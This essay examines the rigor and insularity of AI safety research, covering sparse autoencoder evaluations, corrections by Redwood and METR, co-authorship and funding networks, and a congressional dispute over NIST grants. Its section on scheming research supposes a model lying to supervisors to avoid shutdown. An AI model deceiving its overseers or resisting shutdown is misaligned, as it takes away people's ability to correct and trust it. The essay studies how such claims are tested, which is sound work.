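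The numbers were inconsistent even after review. According to the abstract on the conference's website, adversarial training resulted in "tripling" the time contractors needed without tools. In the paper itself, that time rose from 20 to 44 minutes, slightly more than double.

Critics can fairly say that Redwood was more modest in the paper it wrote for referees than in its blog post. But referees did not review the post, and academics can also write overexcited blog posts and press releases about reviewed papers. Readers on the forum saw the main weakness, and Redwood's eventual correction was franker than anything a referee would normally get into a paper.

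### Sparse autoencoders and the missing comparison

The most expensive of these cases is probably the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, because so many people worked on them. When a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers would like to translate these numbers into concepts that people understand. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by rewriting the list *x* as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

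*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction in activation space, and each *f* is how strongly that direction is present. Training penalizes the autoencoder for reconstructing *x* badly and for using too many directions at once, so for any given word nearly all the *f*s are zero. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to a single concept, such as "legal language" or "the user wants to do harm".

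Two papers made sparse autoencoders popular in 2023. Anthropic published one on its own website, and ICLR accepted the other. Hundreds of variations could score well on reconstruction and sparsity, but those scores don't show that an autoencoder is useful for anything. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* points out that most studies relied on such indirect measures, and relatively few rigorously compared autoencoders with standard methods.

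Those comparisons were published in 2025, and autoencoders did badly in most of them. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark from a mostly Stanford team, tested ways of steering a model, which means making its answers involve a chosen concept. Simple methods beat autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers that look for a property in a model's activations. On average, probes built from autoencoders did worse than plain logistic regression in every kind of setting tested. Simpler tools could also expose flaws in datasets about as well as autoencoders, which had seemed good at this.

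Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of effort into autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reasoned that if the method was a big advance, it should already let them do something useful that they couldn't easily do without it. They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Some contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) that were absent from the training data. Others contained harmful text in a harmless request, such as to repeat the text in capital letters.

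An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder direction couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 directions, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the originals, so the autoencoder seemed to be discarding something relevant.

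The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the team had used them before the test to find and remove accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. The linear probe might otherwise have learned to rely on those differences. Smith and colleagues still concluded that the field had probably over-invested in autoencoders, and gave further work on them a lower priority.

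A competent referee could have asked for a simple baseline in 2023, since referees routinely ask for one. Yet about fifteen months passed between Anthropic's paper and *AxBench*, and review at ICLR didn't stop the enthusiasm. Referees would also have requested the comparison one paper at a time, while the larger mistake was that a whole research community committed itself to a method before anyone knew whether it was useful.

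The way the correction was published supports the defenders. Smith and colleagues released their results as informal notes that they didn't think suited a paper. If formal publication had been their only option, the field might have heard about this negative result much later, or never. Two of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote Kantamneni's paper. So some of the people who had invested most in the method helped show its limits, in both a reviewed paper and an unreviewed post.

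Researchers still disagree about how poorly sparse autoencoders perform. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test with known features, of which autoencoders recovered only 9%. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the result from *AxBench*, using data from several Stack Exchange forums to argue that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, suggest a way to reconcile the findings, which is that autoencoders may be poor at acting on concepts researchers already have in mind but good at discovering new ones. The early work on autoencoders was overconfident, but it would be premature to call the whole approach a mistake.

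### A correction at METR

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* corrected METR's earlier analysis. The figures METR had published in January were too high, and the correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

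A correction of that size matters to anyone who quotes a particular model's score, but it hardly affects the trend. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% cut sets a model back by less than six weeks. A referee might well have asked how much the results depended on METR's statistical assumptions, but finding out would have meant rerunning the analysis, which referees seldom do.

### AI scheming and the apes

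The broadest complaint about rigor comes from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master language. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdote and description, and never worked out a strong theory of what they were testing. They urge people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

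Researchers could easily make each of these mistakes with language models. For example, a model might appear to lie to its supervisors in a transcript, and a researcher might write that it "wanted" to avoid being shut down. But the model learned to write from human text, which includes many stories about machines that lie to their makers, so the transcript may be weak evidence of any goal. A single transcript also can't show how often the behaviour occurs, or whether the researcher's instructions strongly encouraged it. And if researchers haven't defined scheming in advance, they can count almost any odd output as scheming.

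Summerfield and colleagues also worry about who does this research. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they observe that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour. These authors belong to a close community that expects very powerful AI soon, and people who are sincerely worried may be inclined to see what they fear. This is a good reason to check the papers carefully, but it isn't evidence that any of them is wrong. The journalist Sigal Samuel, whom Transformer also quotes, wrote that Summerfield and colleagues want more rigor because they take the danger seriously.

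The complaint about anecdotes is less damaging in safety research than elsewhere. One genuine example is enough to show that a model *can* deceive its overseers, just as one collapsed bridge is enough to show that a design can fail. Averages would hide the cases that matter most. But an example isn't genuine if the model was only playing a part that its instructions had set up, and collecting more transcripts of that kind wouldn't fix the problem.

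A good referee would probably have asked for definitions and for tests of simpler explanations, much as Schwarz did with functional decision theory. But the comparison with apes gives some reason to doubt that universities reliably supply this discipline. The psychologists who tried to teach chimpanzees sign language in the 1970s mostly worked at universities and published in journals. They had the kind of employers, referees and graduate students that AI safety supposedly lacked, and if Summerfield and colleagues are right about them, they still made these mistakes.

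### Ten papers without a replication

The only attempt in this group to measure the field's habits is a small pilot study from July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). It examined ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Four were about RLHF, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Three were about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or other safety evaluations. Two were about mechanistic interpretability and one was about robustness. Navaie, of Lancaster University, coded all ten papers himself.

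| What Navaie looked for | Papers that had it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| A real discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie treats this as his strongest finding and argues that the upper limit of 27.8% shows the practice can't be common. He uses the Wilson interval, which has an upper limit of *z*²/(*n* + *z*²) for a sample with no positive cases, where *n* is the number of papers and *z* is 1.96. For ten papers, that is 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%. Ten papers can establish little, because even if a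 quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would contain none about 6% of the time.

The finding also has a problem that a bigger sample wouldn't fix. Other researchers usually replicate a study after publication, so a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself. A paper could score zero on this measure and have three successful replications a year later. Navaie measured something closer to whether authors arrange an outside check before publishing, which would be an excellent habit but one that few fields have.

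We can't tell from the pilot whether work done outside universities is worse, because it has no comparison group. Navaie sorted the papers by topic and reported no separate results for universities, labs and nonprofits. He also didn't code a matching sample of ordinary machine-learning papers. He writes that independent replications are also uncommon in mainstream AI, where researchers get little reward for breaking published results. If so, ten papers from that field might easily have scored zero too.

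The mixture of topics makes it hard even to describe alignment papers in general. All four papers on red-teaming, safety evaluation or robustness reported worst-case results, and none of the six on RLHF or interpretability did. The overall figure of 40% therefore depends on how many papers of each kind were in the sample. With eight red-teaming papers and two on RLHF, it could have been 80%.

Navaie is open about most of this. He calls the figures indicative, notes that a single coder can't measure the reliability of his own coding, and is working on a sample of at least thirty papers with a second coder. He also credits the field for discussing its limitations so often, though he set a low bar, requiring only a substantive discussion that went beyond boilerplate. It is a little surprising that nine out of ten papers met it, given the field's reputation for overconfidence. The result fits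 the Redwood case, where Redwood acknowledged the work's limits in the paper but made stronger claims in the blog post.

### Who corrected the errors

| Work | Fault | Who exposed it | Where they worked | Time taken | Would ordinary peer review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's convergence theorem | Gaps in the proof | An academic whom Open Philanthropy asked to review it | University | About five months | Possibly, with the right referee |
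| Redwood's injury classifier | Oversold results | Forum readers, then Redwood itself | Mostly nonprofit | About four months to a full correction | No, the paper passed review |
| Sparse autoencoders | Too few comparisons with simple methods | Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Google DeepMind | Universities and a lab | About fifteen months | It could have, but often didn't |
| METR's time horizons | Figures up to 20% too high | METR itself | Nonprofit | About two months from the January figures | Probably not |
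| Research on scheming | Anecdote and weak theory | UK AI Security Institute | Government | No single date | Probably in part |

People in every kind of institution found faults, and several found them in their own work. Redwood and METR corrected themselves publicly, and DeepMind's team argued against a method in which it had invested heavily. A community that only wanted to protect its reputation would not have done this. Defenders can also point out that informal publication let Redwood and DeepMind publish corrections that would have been hard to turn into conference papers.

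The table makes peer review look weaker than it is, though. When a referee finds a broken proof, the author usually repairs it before anyone else sees the paper, and no public correction appears. The problem with MIRI's lemma became public only because Open Philanthropy published the reviews.

University researchers were most useful where the field was short of expertise. A specialist in online learning found gaps in MIRI's proof, and a Stanford team built a benchmark that tested autoencoders against the obvious alternatives. In both cases the work had to be public and clear enough to test, and someone also had to ask the specialist to read MIRI's proof. AI safety researchers did not have to be university employees, so the field could have arranged many more such reviews while staying outside universities. Open Philanthropy showed in 2016 that a funder could arrange them.

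An outside expert who read the work early would have caught some of these faults sooner, but these cases don't show that unreviewed safety research had a higher error rate than reviewed machine learning, as critics usually claim. Misplaced confidence was a bigger problem than outright false results. MIRI says its theorem held up, and the central measurements at Redwood and METR survived or needed only modest changes. The worst case of misplaced confidence was sparse autoencoders, which many researchers worked on for more than a year before anyone had properly compared them with simpler methods. Referees can ask for that comparison in a paper they are reviewing, but they have little influence over which ideas a whole research community believes in.

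## Whether the community closed in on itself

Critics think AI safety became a community in which the same people come up with ideas, judge them and pay for them. Such a community is more likely to hold on to a bad idea. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, calls the field "dynamic, yet insular" and says it developed mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and overlapping funders.

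"Insular" can mean at least four things. Researchers may write papers mostly with each other, read and cite mostly each other, depend on the same few funders, or live and socialize together. Specialists in every field do some of this. Knot theorists mostly write papers with other knot theorists because hardly anyone else could help, and nobody objects. Insularity becomes a problem when competent outsiders who disagree can't get a hearing, or when insiders have too much to lose by disagreeing.

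| Kind of tie | Ordinary specialization | A closed community |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | People work with others who have the right skills | They avoid skilled people who don't share their views |
| Reading and citation | People read whatever bears on their problem | They miss relevant work from elsewhere |
| Funding | Funders support a field they know well | Researchers can't afford to annoy one funder |
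| Social life | Colleagues become friends | Friendship affects whose claims people check |

### Who writes with whom

The best data are on co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how often AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In tests, the keyword search let through 41% of irrelevant papers for safety and 56% for ethics, so they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, discard papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. The model's decisions closely matched those of two human annotators.

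Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched. A paper that matched only safety terms scored 1, and one that matched only ethics terms scored 0. About 45% of the papers were purely about safety, 46% were purely about ethics and 9.5% were mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers in the sample.

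They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, it is the share of collaborations in which both people belong to the same camp:

homophily = (*SS* + *EE*) / (*SS* + *EE* + *SE*)

Here *SS* is the number of collaborations between two safety researchers, *EE* the number between two ethics researchers, and *SE* the number between one of each. The result was 83.1%. If the camps were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, it would be about 50%.

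Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own camp, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps lowers each camp's figure but is counted only once in the overall calculation. The percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 were between ethics researchers and 17 were between the two camps. So safety researchers stayed within their camp in 47 of their 64 collaborations, and ethics researchers did in 36 of their 53. Overall, 83 of the 100 collaborations were within a camp.

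The gap between 73.5% and 68.2% isn't evidence that safety researchers are more cliquish. Both camps have the same 17 outside collaborations, so whichever has more internal ones will get the higher percentage. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the percentage was slightly higher for ethics researchers, at 75.9% against 74.4% for safety researchers.

Part of the 83.1% probably comes from the method. A joint paper counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to look alike even if they chose each other for some other reason. Roytburg and Miller ruled out chance by reassigning the labels at random 1,000 times, but this separates authors' labels from their papers, so it can't correct for this effect.

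Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had matched both safety and ethics terms. Every collaboration across the divide must include at least one author with a mixed record, because a paper shared by a safety-only author and an ethics-only author would have to match only safety terms and also only ethics terms, which is impossible. Roytburg and Miller describe the people behind the 83.1% as "exclusively focused" on one subject or the other, which is too strong.

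Roytburg and Miller's claim about how fragile the connections are also needs a correction. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the camps, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between people in the two camps, and the top 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. After they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost any co-author network will have a few prolific people with many co-authors at its center, whatever its members study.

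The distance between researchers is better evidence of a divide. A chain of at most five steps joined 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But chains of that length joined 23.6% of pairs within safety and only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. A typical ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, which doesn't fit a picture of two closed groups.

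All this is evidence of a division inside the academic literature, but it has little bearing on whether the community outside universities closed in on itself. Roytburg and Miller sampled only conference papers, which left out preprints and researchers who post only on the Alignment Forum. They also defined safety much more broadly than the critics do. Their search terms included "explainability" and "AI robustness", and a paper on making a chatbot less likely to produce harmful text would count. Many of the authors they counted as safety researchers may never have read LessWrong or met anyone from effective altruism.

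They also didn't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and language processing, so it's hard to say how much of the separation is ordinary specialization. They didn't test Summerfield and colleagues' narrower worry about overlapping authorship among papers on AI scheming either.

### Who reads whom

People can read each other's work without writing a paper together, so the obvious test would be to count how often alignment writers cite outsiders and how often outsiders cite them. The count would need to include forum posts as well as papers. Kirchner and colleagues analysed a collection of both forum posts and preprints in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), and found a fast-growing field with several subfields emerging in parallel. This counts a little against the idea that everyone works on the same thing, though people in different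 subfields can still share the same assumptions and ignore the same outsiders.

Without citation counts, the evidence is limited to complaints and individual cases. The most specific complaint comes from researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They told the publication Transformer that many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage properly with mainstream academic venues, and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

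Transformer names no such method, but sparse autoencoders come close. In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues published *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* at a leading NLP conference. Language systems at the time represented each word as a fixed list of numbers that people couldn't interpret. Faruqui's team converted each list into a longer one that was mostly zeros, hoping its entries would be easier to understand. Sparse autoencoders apply much the same idea to the activations inside a large language model.

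Calling this plagiarism or even ignorance would be unfair, because Anthropic put "dictionary learning", an established name for this family of methods, in the title of its 2023 paper. But Faruqui and colleagues had also tested their new lists against the original ones on standard tasks, and the sparse autoencoder community went more than a year without enough such comparisons. If newcomers did neglect the older literature, they may have lost more by missing its habits of testing than by missing any particular invention.

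NLP researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that the demand for advisers had pushed some academics in their field to take up mechanistic interpretability. They joked that "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If they're right, money and eager students drew academics towards the new community, which one wouldn't expect if it kept outsiders away. These incentives also gave academics a reason to adopt the newcomers' vocabulary instead of insisting on their own.

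The Alignment Forum deliberately keeps people out. To become members, writers must win "significant trust" from existing members, and Transformer reports that one way to do this is to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. According to the moderators, working on alignment professionally isn't enough, so even a professor who has published widely on the subject would still have to earn that trust. Journals have gatekeepers too, but an editor can accept a stranger's first submission. But anyone can post on LessWrong itself, so outsiders can still present their work, and the rule mainly denies them the credential of membership.

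A dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning shows how academics and alignment writers can each feel that the other side hasn't read their work. Researchers at Berkeley introduced this model in 2016. In it, a person and a robot both work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. One of the researchers later complained on Twitter that alignment writers had misunderstood the model, attacking it as a failed solution to alignment problems when he had meant it as a precise language for analysing them.

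A LessWrong administrator replied that the site had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on the idea, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He also said that a more prominent co-author had publicly promoted it as much more than a language, so critics were answering a claim someone had made. The academic had never explained his view on LessWrong and saw no reason to, given how exhausting it was to engage there without sharing the community's beliefs.

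With a hundred posts on the idea, the community clearly hadn't ignored it. But another researcher who had worked with the Berkeley group recalled that the academic had explained his real purpose to him and several others in person, starting around 2017. The researcher had never written this up. A colleague did make the point in a series of forum posts, but it got little discussion. So for years one of the best answers to the critics circulated mainly in conversations that someone reading the forum from another city would not have heard.

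Defenders can reply that outsiders didn't read the safety literature either. The same administrator said he'd had dozens of frustrating conversations with academics who dismissed arguments about controlling smarter-than-human systems because they thought such systems were impossible or very far off. That belief is a reason not to work on the problem, but it doesn't answer the argument that such systems would be difficult to control if they did exist. Saphra told Transformer that academics had been wary of people worried about existential risk the way people are wary of a missionary. These attitudes help explain why alignment researchers mostly talked to each other, but the researchers still missed criticism that could have corrected their mistakes, whether outside experts were unwelcome or uninterested.

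### Who pays and who socializes with whom

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, make the most developed argument that the field's social life shapes its beliefs. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research and prize competitions.

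Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other in the AI safety community. They imagine an undergraduate who wants to use computer science ethically. She joins a student group, where she reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then finds the community's forums and decides to devote her career to reducing risk from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds large language models, and in her spare time she reads safety papers that community members have posted. At each stage, the people who help her choose a career also supply the claims that make it seem important.

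That describes something real, but much of it would also be true of economics, where departments recruit undergraduates, teach them what counts as a good argument and then employ some of them. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately don't study parallel communities such as AI ethics in any depth, so they can't show that AI safety is unusual. They also emphasize that its members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organizations. This can spread the community's assumptions, but it also puts members in daily contact with people who don't share them. When someone posted the start of their paper on LessWrong, it got three comments. None engaged with the paper's argument, and one reader complained that the main point was hard to find.

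Transformer's December 2025 report gives more detail about particular people and sums of money. It discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder, so the network it criticizes also paid for it. This is some evidence that the network tolerates dissent, though readers can't know what a publication with other funders would have added.

Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024, roughly $100 million a year, to recipients working on the arrival of transformative AI, including nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. Donors from the same circle also fund training programmes such as MATS and ARENA. Funding is concentrated partly because US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, which left organizations with few other sources of money.

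METR is Transformer's main example. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. It has also hired former employees of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organization. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. By the time of Transformer's report, Christiano headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

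None of this shows that METR has been lenient with anyone. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts in good faith, and the report contains no case in which a personal tie changed a finding. People who have worked at a frontier lab are also the most likely to know how to test its models. But if METR did bias a result, many of the people best placed to notice would be its funders, former colleagues and friends.

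Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. This is plausible, because researchers have good reason to notice what funders like. But Google DeepMind also invested heavily in the approach and later cut some of it back, and it didn't need an outside grant to do either.

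The social ties are even closer than the financial ones. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without several close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier lab. In some EA and rationalist circles (rationalists being the community around LessWrong), researchers live with, date and spend their time online with only one another. This is a journalist's impression rather than survey data, and it may not hold outside the Bay Area. But ties this close could easily make disagreement harder, since a researcher who decides that a colleague's agenda is worthless may have to say so to a friend or housemate.

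### What people in the field thought

Many insiders agree that the field is too insular. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and published the results as *Big Picture AI Safety*. He asked them whether the community had made any big mistakes, and eight brought up insularity. He hadn't offered them a list to choose from, so others may have agreed without thinking to mention it.

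The eight meant quite different things by it:

- Two thought the field had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics.
- Two wanted more contact with academia, partly because forum posts get less peer review.
- Two thought researchers with backgrounds in mathematics and computing undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield complained that they treat human values as a fixed list that everyone could agree on, while social scientists think values emerge from how people interact.
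- Two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe, because it puts newcomers off.
- Ajeya Cotra thought some groups, such as MIRI, had been too secretive about their results.
- Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things their way.

These add up to ten, so some people must have given more than one reason. Only the two who wanted more contact with academia were complaining directly about bypassing universities. Moving the research to universities would probably have reduced secrecy, since academics need to publish. It's less clear that it would have helped with the other complaints, since a computer science department can ignore the sociologists at its own university, and academics often use jargon too.

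Four interviewees thought people in the field deferred too much to a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Three thought the community was too cosy with the leading AI companies. Safety staff at those companies may want their employer to win the AI race, and their contracts can limit what they say about the company even after they leave. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, the nonprofit that published the interviews, wanted more voices independent of corporate interests, for example in universities.

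McLean warns against treating his interviews as a scientific survey. He chose people partly for their range of opinion and partly because he could reach them. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the sample leaves out the outsiders an insular community would have ignored. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticized it. Eight of 17 is therefore a poor estimate of how common the complaint is across the field, but the interviews do show that some people who take the risk seriously make it too.

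### Whether closeness helps

The usual defence is that close contact makes research faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, he found it much easier to message someone he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. A friend's recommendation may be more informative than a degree. A small nonprofit can waste months on a bad hire, which matters to people who expect very powerful AI within a few years.

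This argument is stronger for hiring than for checking claims. Altair could trust an acquaintance to be competent and honest because he had seen how that person worked. But people who have talked together for years are also likely to share blind spots, however honest they are. When Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether MIRI's proofs were sound, it got the most useful answer from an academic who had no part in MIRI's work. A community that hires people it knows can still send its papers to reviewers it doesn't know, and it would lose only a little of the speed by doing so.

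Defenders also argue that other fields are just as close. Academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two university jobs in the same place. Many small scientific specialities center on a few laboratories whose leaders trained one another's students. Nobody has compared friendships or marriages in AI safety with those in a field such as string theory, so critics can't claim that AI safety's social life is unusually closed.

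AI safety compares less well with academia on funding. Academic grant panels also consist largely of people from the applicant's own field and can be just as prone to fashion. But a biologist whose project one agency dislikes can usually try another, or teach for a living while she looks for support. An alignment nonprofit that fell out with Coefficient Giving would have had far fewer alternatives.

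## Whether outsiders trusted the field less

Critics also say that AI safety researchers lost outsiders' trust, even if their findings were sound, by working without university affiliations or journal peer review. How true this is depends on who the outsiders are. Scientists can read a paper's methods, and they show confidence in it by building on its results. Governments show confidence in researchers by hiring them, funding their work and acting on their advice, though they also care whether the advice suits their politics. A government may fully trust a physicist on a secret weapons programme who has published nothing. Most of the public knows AI safety only from the news. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilization, but people can believe that without having heard of any alignment researchers, so the evidence about scientists and governments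 is more useful.

### The House letter to NIST

The best evidence for the critics is a letter of 14 December 2023 from six members of the House Science Committee to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. President Biden had just given NIST an AI Safety Institute, which would pay outside groups to do research. The signers were the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees.

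In one of the six extracts published in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023), lawmakers told NIST that findings in the AI safety community were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after experts have criticized it. They complained that the field disagreed about its own scope and definitions, and they expected NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal research money. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, they also didn't want NIST to pay for evaluation methods that lacked validity or for research conducted under corporate secrecy.

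Politicians from both parties cited the lack of review as a reason to distrust the field, which is close to what critics of bypassing academia would predict.

According to their footnotes, the work the lawmakers objected to included a Microsoft paper, an essay on general intelligence, a statement on extinction risk from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and a report on biological weapons from RAND, a policy research organization that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Microsoft doesn't depend on EA donors, and neither it nor the essay belongs to the nonprofit world that critics usually have in mind. The extinction statement is a single sentence with no data, so a referee would have had nothing to check. The lawmakers also relied on a rebuttal that they cited as a preprint. This doesn't make the rebuttal wrong, but it suggests that they found unreviewed work too useful to leave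 out even while demanding peer review.

Part of the complaint was about how NIST handled the grants, not the quality of the research. In Politico's account of how the dispute began, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Lucas's spokesperson said NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it planned to give research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December. Lawmakers would have had reason to object to this even if both groups had been university departments.

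Two unnamed people told Politico that RAND was one of the groups, but neither the committee nor NIST confirmed it. One of the sources, a policy specialist at a major technology company, asked how RAND could take money from both Open Philanthropy and the government for the same work, and complained that people worried about existential risk used no benchmarks. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND that year totaled more than $15 million. The lawmakers didn't name RAND as a grantee in their letter, so the objection to EA money comes from Politico's sources. An employee of a big technology company may also have their own reasons to want a safety group kept out of government.

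### RAND's reply and its second study

A RAND spokeswoman disputed the charge, saying that the committee had misrepresented the report and that it had gone through RAND's usual quality checks, including peer review. Her response comes from a garbled repost of an updated version of the article, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), so the gist is more reliable than the wording.

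Both sides could be right, because Politico had described the report as lacking *academic* peer review, which differs from RAND's own review. In RAND's next report on the subject, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) thank four people for reviewing their work in detail. One was on RAND's staff, and two others, including a Georgetown professor, held part-time RAND posts. Only the fourth, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, is listed with no RAND position. A journal editor would normally look for reviewers with no tie to the authors' employer. RAND's reviewers may have been tough, but the list would not greatly reassure an outsider worried about self-referential research.

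The lawmakers had cited a provisional report. RAND summarized the initial findings in a newsletter, saying that language models could produce worrying answers about biological attacks, but that nobody yet knew whether these were worse than what anyone could find online. On 25 January, six weeks after the lawmakers' letter, RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) announced a new report that examined this question.

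Mouton and colleagues set up 12 teams of three researchers, who played the part of attackers and had up to seven weeks to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9. The researchers then combined the two scores into a measure of viability:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

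This formula gives a low score to a plan that is strong in one respect but very weak in the other. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets a 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning such an attack.

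The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, though. The 12 published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so chatbots could have improved the plans by nearly a quarter without the study detecting it. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They thought the differences between teams mattered more than the chatbots did, and they wanted more teams in future. RAND was less careful in its publicity, which claimed that language models don't increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might be an overstatement, since the experiment tested only planning.

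RAND's experiment fits poorly with the idea that EA money had bought alarming conclusions. Mouton and colleagues say the funding came from gifts from RAND's supporters and RAND's own income, but they don't name the donors. Whoever the donors were, RAND published a reassuring result just after taking millions from a funder worried about catastrophic risks. RAND also cited the committee's press release in support of developing better ways to measure AI risk, so it seems to have taken the criticism as a reason to show its evidence.

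A year after the reassuring 2024 study, two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that newer models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The models had changed, so this doesn't show that the 2024 study was wrong. But a government that had relied on that study alone to decide whom to trust would soon have had to reconsider.

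### What NIST did next

NIST told Politico that it was considering a competitive process and hadn't decided anything. In September 2024 it announced a $6 million centre for AI evaluation at Carnegie Mellon University (NIST, 2024). The money came from an existing programme for measurement research, and the centre was meant to support a different part of NIST, its AI Innovation Lab. The centre looks like just what the committee wanted, but there is no sign that the letter led to it.

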